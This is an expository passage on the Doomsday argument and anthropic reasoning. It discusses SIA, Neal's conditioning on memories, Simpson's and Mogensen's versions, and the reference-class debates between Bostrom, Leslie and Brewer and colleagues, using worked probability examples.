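The other answer is that the philosopher may be right about crowded universes. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Neal (2006) compares a theory that planets like ours form only in a small part of the galaxy with a theory that they form everywhere. He imagines that a dozen intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of every star, including the Sun. These beings exist on either theory, so their own existence gives them no reason to prefer one. When they discover us, they have found a star with an inhabited planet, which is ordinary evidence that such planets are common. If only 1% of stars could have one on the restrictive theory, the odds shift by a factor of a hundred toward the theory that they form everywhere.

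These neighbours could share all their evidence with us, and Neal argues that we should then reach the same conclusion as they do. We do if we accept SIA. People who reject SIA can also agree with the neighbours, but only by putting both kinds of being in one reference class, and their shared answer then depends on how numerous the star-dwellers are. This is a good argument for SIA when theories differ on how densely observers fill a universe of fixed size. It doesn't apply to Bostrom's original example, where the universes differ in size, and Neal thinks no clear conclusion follows there.

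### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal wants to replace both SIA and the self-sampling assumption. He proposes that you reason from the fact that someone with exactly your knowledge and memories exists, but not from the fact that this person is you.

Neal tests the method on an experiment with between 1 and 20 participants, where each number is equally likely beforehand. Once you learn that you are a participant, it seems right that 20 participants should be twenty times as probable as one. The method gives this answer because someone with your exact history is about twenty times as likely to be among 20 participants as to be the only one.

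The method also applies to birth rank. Your memories include the knowledge that about 60 billion people were born before you. The chance that the 60 billionth or so human has your memories is tiny, but it is the same whether 200 billion or 200 trillion people are born in total, because later births don't affect it. The Doomsday argument gave your rank a probability of 1/N. This factor never appears in Neal's calculation, so there is no shift for SIA to cancel. Your rank rules out totals smaller than itself but doesn't change the relative probabilities of the others, so Doom Soon stays at 5%.

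The method gives nearly the same results as combining the two assumptions, so it also tends to support the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. But once a universe is so large that someone with your memories almost certainly exists somewhere in it, the method gives no extra support to a larger one. Neal roughly estimates that such a universe would have to be about 10^(30 billion) times larger than the part we can observe. He confines his main argument to smaller universes, where duplicates of you are unlikely.

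In *Apocalypse Now?*, the cosmologist Simpson (2016) argues that this use of memories is a fallacy. Suppose all you know about a lottery is that one particular set of six numbers once came up. If someone picked that set from the list of results, you learn nothing about how many draws there have been. It would be evidence of many draws only if someone had chosen the numbers in advance. Simpson says that your memories are like numbers picked from the results, but Neal has to treat them like numbers chosen in advance, so his method still depends on the disputed question of whether you were bound to be among the people who exist.

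In his anthropic decision theory, Stuart Armstrong avoids that dispute by asking what people in your position should do instead of what they should believe. Someone who cares about total welfare will then act as if SIA were true, and someone who cares about average welfare will act as if the Doomsday argument were sound.

### Two attempts to rebuild the argument

Simpson also offers a version of the Doomsday argument that is meant to work even if SIA is true. He compares civilizations to urns of different sizes, each with its balls numbered from 1. Someone mixes all the balls together and draws one with a fairly low number. This favours many small urns over a few large ones, because many small urns would put a larger share of low numbers in the mixture. Simpson argues that SIA doesn't change this, because it favours a large total number of balls, which many small urns can supply as well as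 a few large ones.

To get a forecast, Simpson assumes that the sizes of civilizations follow a Pareto distribution, which has many small values and a few enormous ones and also fits the populations of cities. He gives equal prior weight to every order of magnitude for the smallest size. The chance that the total number of humans will exceed N is then the number born so far divided by N. With about 100 billion past births and a constant 140 million a year, this gives humankind an even chance of lasting another 700 years. The chance of extinction this century is 13%, which he describes as a catastrophic risk of about 0.2% a year.

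Simpson's argument is weak because it assumes that the total number of observers is independent of how large civilizations grow. If the total is fixed, there must be fewer civilizations when they are larger. But the number of civilizations may depend on how often intelligent life arises, and in that case longer-lived civilizations add to the total. SIA then raises the probability that civilizations are long-lived by exactly the factor by which Simpson's calculation lowers it. Neal had made the same point ten years earlier. In his method, only the number of species that reach your birth rank matters, not how long they continue afterwards.

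Even someone who accepts Simpson's assumption should be wary of the 0.2% figure. His formula is the same as Gott's rule applied to births, so it also ignores the evidence about actual threats.

Mogensen's version replaces birth rank with importance. Many writers believe that we live in an unusually dangerous period, after which humanity will either be extinct or have spread far enough to be safe. If so, people alive now can affect an enormous future, and nobody later will have as much influence. Mogensen supposes that 10 billion people live during this period. They are 10% of all humans if the total is 100 billion, but only 0.01% if it is 100 trillion. You are a thousand times more likely to find yourself among them if the total is the smaller one, so a 5% prior for early extinction again rises to about 98%.

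Mogensen argues that SIA cannot cancel this shift because another shift has already offset it. Following Monton, he holds that simply knowing where you are favours a small population, and that this cancels SIA. Learning your birth rank then adds nothing, because if your place is occupied on both hypotheses, you already know that you come before all the extra people who exist only on the larger one. Your importance does not follow from your location, so he concludes that learning it shifts the probability towards a small population again, with nothing left to offset the change.

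His own figures count against this conclusion. Your location already puts you among the 100 billion people who exist on either hypothesis, and on both, ten billion of them live in the dangerous period. Once you know your location, your chance of being one of the important people is therefore one in ten on either hypothesis, so discovering that you are one doesn't change the odds between the hypotheses.

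Mogensen suggests a different way to resist the argument. He first considers the possibility that the danger never passes, which would make our position ordinary even in a long history. This is little comfort, because a constant risk of 15% per century makes extinction within 450 years more likely than not. He leans towards a second answer, which questions whether we are important at all. The problems may be so large and complicated that nothing an individual does has any real effect on the long-run future. In that case we are not unusual, and the argument's starting premise is false. He is unsure whether this answer would make reducing the risk of extinction a lower priority.

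## Which beings count, and why Bostrom finds the argument inconclusive

Step III compares two totals, so its result depends on who counts towards them. Extinction is only one way for the number of humans to stay small, and *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* includes several others among its loopholes.

Suppose that within a century or two people turn themselves into a vastly more advanced species. If these posthumans fall outside our reference class, the human total stays near 200 billion even if our descendants fill the galaxy. The argument then implies only that the change will probably come before the human total far exceeds the number who have lived so far.

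The table below works through three futures with invented priors. Humankind and its successors together number 200 billion in the first future and 200 trillion in the other two.

| Future | Prior | After birth rank, if posthumans don't count | After birth rank, if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction after 200 billion humans | 5% | 5.3% | 98.1% |
| Posthumans replace us after 200 billion humans | 90% | 94.7% | 1.8% |
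| 200 trillion ordinary humans | 5% | 0.005% | 0.1% |

The inference is the same in both columns. If posthumans don't count, it nearly rules out a galaxy full of people like us. But extinction stays about as likely as before, because our birth rank is equally probable whether humans go extinct or posthumans replace them.

Similarly, if the population fell, a small number of long-lived people could take more than a million years to add the 140 billion births that would bring the total from 60 billion to 200 billion. We cannot use our birth rank to distinguish that future from early extinction with the same total. *The Doomsday Argument* therefore restates the conclusion as a choice among possibilities in which humankind ends soon, its numbers shrink, it becomes something else, or the prior probability of an early end was so low that we will probably last a long time anyway. Bostrom thinks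 even this would be a remarkable result. But we would still need ordinary evidence to choose among these futures.

The inference itself breaks down if there are infinitely many humans. Everyone would be "infinitely early", whatever her birth rank. If we extended the rule of dividing the prior probability of each total number of humans by that total, an infinite future would get a probability of zero, however good the evidence for it. In his book, Bostrom suggests that a theory of infinite cases might use the density of observers in space instead of their number, but he does not develop one. Density in space would not obviously help with a sequence of births that has a beginning but no end.

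### Leslie's answer

Leslie suspected that not much depends on the reference class. He argued that the next few centuries will be heavily populated if all goes well, and that there is little chance people will by then have transferred human thought to machines they would call human. Bostrom objected in 2002 that many people who had studied the matter expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. He also thought that the trouble in defining the class might be a sign that the argument itself is flawed.

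Leslie also proposed letting the question determine the class. Suppose the numbered balls in an urn have different colours and you want to know how many are red. Red shades into pink and orange, but you can decide which shades to include, check whether the ball you drew has one of them, and calculate as before. Likewise, someone who wants to know how long two-armed humans will last can count only two-armed humans, and someone interested in our godlike descendants can include them.

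On this view, a person with hemophilia could estimate how many hemophiliacs there will ever be from the number born before her. Bostrom thinks this seems reasonable only because we assume hemophiliacs will remain a constant share of humankind. Gene therapy might instead eliminate the condition long before humans die out. Her place among all hemophiliacs would then be less unusual, but this hardly gives her a special reason to expect the therapy to succeed.

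Other reference classes lead to absurd forecasts. One such class is everyone born either on the same day as you or after 2002. If births continued at a steady rate, you would be in the first 1/32 of this class by the end of January 2003. Someone using this class in 2002 should therefore have expected humankind to end within months.

Leslie replied, crediting Carter, that we should adjust the priors to suit the class. The prior probability that humankind would end in the week you were born is tiny, so a class that starts with that week should not alarm you.

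Bostrom's third example shows why this fails. Suppose you are sure that the people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humankind does, and you give a 25% prior probability to this happening before 2100. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that surviving past 2100 would make the total number of humans ten times larger and the number who know about Crick and Watson a hundred times larger. Using all humans as the reference class raises the 25% to 77%, while using only those who know about Crick and Watson raises it to 97%. Both results are probabilities of the same event and start from the same prior, so no adjustment of the prior can make both right. You have to settle on one class at a time, and Leslie's proposal gives you no way to choose it.

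### Adam, Eve and the wounded deer

Putting all intelligent observers in a single reference class would remove the need to choose which beings count. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom shows what we would then have to accept.

Adam and Eve are the only observers so far, and they know that if Eve has a child, they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry. It argues that their chance of being the first two people is less than one in a billion if more than two billion people will ever live, but 100% if Eve never conceives. So even if ordinary evidence puts her risk of pregnancy at one half, the serpent concludes, she should now put it below one in a billion.

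In another version, Adam wants an easy hunt. He and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning, which ordinarily has a one in ten thousand chance of happening. Because two billion people will live if no deer comes, the odds of a deer rise from 1:9,999 to about 100,000:1.

Bostrom denies that this gives Adam any power over deer. An outsider who knew the same facts, but was not one of the first two people, would still put the chance of a deer appearing at one in ten thousand, and if Adam tried the scheme it would almost certainly fail. As with the caveman objection, one misled person at the start of history does not refute the self-sampling assumption. Bostrom still finds it hard to accept that Adam and Eve would be rational to hold these beliefs, even with complete knowledge of human reproduction and the habits of deer.

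Leslie rejects the serpent's advice because he thinks the reasoning works smoothly only if the future is already as good as determined. Bostrom disagrees, and adds that we can suppose Eve knows she lives in a deterministic world.

Neal gives a more realistic example. You live in a Himalayan village of about 100 people, and visitors tell you that it is the highest permanent settlement in the world. Judging by the other things they say, the world's population is equally likely to be a few million or a few billion. If you reason as a random sample of all humans, living in the highest settlement should make you favour the few million by a thousand to one.

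These cases have the same structure as Step III. In each, someone knows that she belongs to a small group that exists under both hypotheses, and infers that the rest of the class is probably small too. Bostrom admits that someone who is comfortable with these results can keep using the universal class, but he is uncomfortable with them and takes them as a reason to look for another theory.

### From observers to observer-moments

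The 1999 essay left that theory for later. Bostrom's thesis, *Observational selection effects and probability* (2000), offered a version of the self-sampling assumption that avoids the paradoxes and doesn't lead to the Doomsday argument. The fullest account is in *Observation Selection Theory*, chapter 10 of *Anthropic Bias*.

An observer-moment is a brief stretch of one observer's life. The strong self-sampling assumption says you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all observer-moments in its reference class. Suppose a man with severe amnesia, the only observer who ever exists, spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another. He should always be two-thirds confident that he is in the first room, because two-thirds of his observer-moments are there.

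Dividing lives into moments allows the same person to belong to different reference classes at different times. In *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom applies this to a version of the cubicles in Step II, again with ten people after tails and a hundred after heads. They learn their cubicle numbers only in the afternoon. He puts the morning moments in one class and the afternoon moments of people in cubicles 1 to 10, who still don't know how the coin landed, in another. People in higher cubicles know that it landed heads, so their afternoon moments are in a third.

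| | Morning, cell unknown | Afternoon, in cell 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of your class in cell 7 if tails | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Share of your class in cell 7 if heads | 1/100 | 1/10 |
| Probability of tails | 50%, or 91% on the supposition that you are in cell 7 | 50% |

In the morning you reason as in Step II. In the afternoon your reference class has ten members whichever way the coin landed, so being in cell 7 is no evidence about the coin.

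This seems to violate Bayes' theorem, since in the morning you were committed to 91% if you turned out to be in cell 7. Bostrom answers that you have lost a piece of information as well as gained one. In the morning you knew that you were ignorant of your cell number, and in the afternoon that is no longer true. Such a loss normally makes no difference, but he argues that you may treat it as relevant here because the problem concerns what people know about their own position.

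We can treat the doomsday case in the same way. People today and people in a distant, crowded future would differ in what they know at least as much as the morning and afternoon moments do. If we put them in different classes, our birth rank doesn't favour either hypothesis, and the probability of Doom Soon stays at 5%.

In the cubicle example, this reasoning can lose you money. In the morning, you would think $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $11 if the coin landed tails, with a refund if your cell number turns out to be above 10. In the afternoon, after finding yourself in cell 7, you would think $5.50 a fair price for the same ticket. If you bought it in the morning and sold it in the afternoon at those prices, you would lose $4.50 whichever way the coin landed. People thinking about doomsday cannot be exploited in this way, because they have always known roughly when they lived.

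### How much freedom there is

Someone who puts all the moments in one class gets an afternoon answer of 91% instead of 50%. Bostrom thinks reasonable people may differ here, and he does not claim that 50% is the only rational answer. He writes that this freedom means "only that more than one thing goes", not that every answer is acceptable.

A reference class can be too narrow, for example. Suppose that on one theory, two of the world's three inhabitants have black beards and one has a white beard, while on an equally plausible theory the numbers are reversed. If you have a black beard, your confidence in the first theory should rise to two-thirds. But if your reference class contains only people whose experience is indistinguishable from yours, everyone in it has a black beard on either theory, so your confidence stays at one half.

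The same mistake would make cosmology impossible. In a large enough universe, some observers will measure the wrong value of almost anything, because of faulty instruments or hallucinations, so the mere fact that someone has made your measurement is not evidence for any theory. You need to be able to say that most observers would get your result if the theory were true, which requires a reference class that includes observers who got other results.

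A class only slightly wider than the narrowest one solves this problem. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of the book, Bostrom draws the general lesson that an argument is scientifically respectable to the extent that it gives the same answer for every class a reasonable person might choose. His explanation of why drivers so often find themselves in the slow lane also passes this test. Slow lanes contain more drivers at any moment, and the explanation works for almost any class that doesn't treat drivers in fast lanes as a different kind of observer.

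The Doomsday argument does badly by this standard because it works only if people in the far future belong to our class, even if they have different beliefs and concerns and perhaps a different kind of brain. It is stronger against a future containing enormous numbers of people in states of mind very like ours, since even a fairly narrow class would include them. It is weakest against the future that most interests Bostrom, in which our descendants survive in some very different form.

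Bostrom finds the argument inconclusive because it persuades only people who already use a suitably inclusive reference class, and people can be rational without using one. He finds no error in the arithmetic, and he rejects the self-indication assumption, which would have cancelled the shift in probability toward early extinction.

### Is the choice arbitrary?

Bostrom defends this freedom by comparing it to the choice of a prior. Most Bayesians accept that reasonable people can start from somewhat different probabilities about the world, so he sees no reason they can't also differ in how they treat information about their own place in it.

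Neal thinks the comparison fails because a prior reflects what someone believes about the world, whereas a choice of reference class has no connection to any factual belief. He says that if the choice reflects anything, it is an ethical judgement, which should not change the probability of extinction.

The objection is a good one because two people could agree about every threat, every possible population and their own birth rank, and still give Doom Soon probabilities of 5% and 98% if they chose different reference classes. If they disagreed about the risk of an asteroid, they could look for asteroids, but no discovery would show either of them that she had chosen the wrong class. Bostrom requires that classes not rest on arbitrary differences. This narrows the dispute but doesn't end it, because he has no exact definition of an arbitrary difference. He suspects that some subjective choice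 will always remain.

But the objection doesn't help the Doomsday argument, which needs a reference class as much as Bostrom's theory does. Neal gives this dependence as his main reason for calling the argument absurd. He and Bostrom agree that the result varies with the class. Neal concludes that we should stop reasoning from reference classes, while Bostrom concludes that we should trust such reasoning only where the choice of class makes little difference.

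### *Homo sapiens* and the genus *Homo*

Brewer and colleagues deny that there is a real problem. They argue that any class large enough for the question gives the same substantive answer, and that the answers seem to conflict only because people express the unknowns as population sizes instead of proportions.

Their argument relies on a simple rule about nested groups. The proportion of the world's people who were born in Sydney equals the proportion born in Australia multiplied by the proportion of Australians born in Sydney. They apply this to a woman called Alice, who knows her birth rank within *Homo sapiens*. If she reasons as a random member of her species, the probability of being Alice is 1 divided by the number of *Homo sapiens* who will ever live. If she reasons as a random member of the genus *Homo*, which also includes extinct relatives such as Neanderthals, it is 1 divided by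 the larger total for the genus. In symbols, with *f* for the proportion of the genus that belongs to our species:

1/N(genus) = *f* × 1/N(species)

The two probabilities differ only by the factor *f*. If *f* is the same on every hypothesis, it cancels when Alice compares the hypotheses. Suppose our species makes up half of the genus whether 200 billion or 200 trillion of us will live. The genus then totals 400 billion or 400 trillion. The larger total is still 1,000 times the smaller, so the probability of Doom Soon still rises from 5% to 98%. Brewer and colleagues therefore keep the 1/N penalty, which they regard as mild, on large human totals. They think Alice can do one doomsday calculation for her species and another for her genus without contradiction.

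The example works because *f* doesn't depend on how long humankind lasts, but in the cases that worried Bostrom, it does. If our posthuman successors belong to the genus but not to the species, *f* is close to 1 if we die out soon and about one in a thousand if they fill the galaxy. Choosing between species and genus then means choosing between the last two columns of the table of three futures, where the probability of extinction is 5.3% or 98.1%.

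Brewer and colleagues can answer that a question about the whole genus requires the larger class. That answer settles the genus case, but not the earlier example of a million small civilizations and a million large ones. There, all humans are a large enough class for asking how many humans there will be, and using that class gives a 98% probability that humankind is small. Using the larger class of all intelligent beings gives 5%, because the human share of that class depends on how many humans there will be. Brewer and colleagues recognise that unknown proportions and totals can depend on each other in this way, and say that they usually will. Their mathematics can handle such cases, but the answer can then differ between sufficiently large classes. They offer intuitive arguments for their general claim and leave a formal theory of reference classes to later work.

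They also disagree with Bostrom about small classes. On their view, a class gives wrong results if it leaves out some of the people you are asking about, so a question about the total number of humans needs a class that includes all of them, even those in the far future. Bostrom avoids the doomsday conclusion by leaving some of them out. They adopt this rule because, if Alice's class shrinks to Alice alone, the 1/N factor disappears and their method turns into Neal's, which favors crowded universes as the presumptuous philosopher does.

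Bostrom also rejects the narrowest possible class, but he does so because of misleading observations in large universes. In the doomsday case itself, losing the 1/N factor only leaves the prior unchanged. The unwelcome consequences come from using the same narrow class in cosmology, which Bostrom's theory doesn't require because it lets the class change with the context. The rule that Brewer and colleagues propose has the advantage of preventing people from narrowing the class just to escape a conclusion they dislike. Bostrom does choose his classes partly by their results, and he says so when he cites Adam and Eve as a reason for giving up the universal class.
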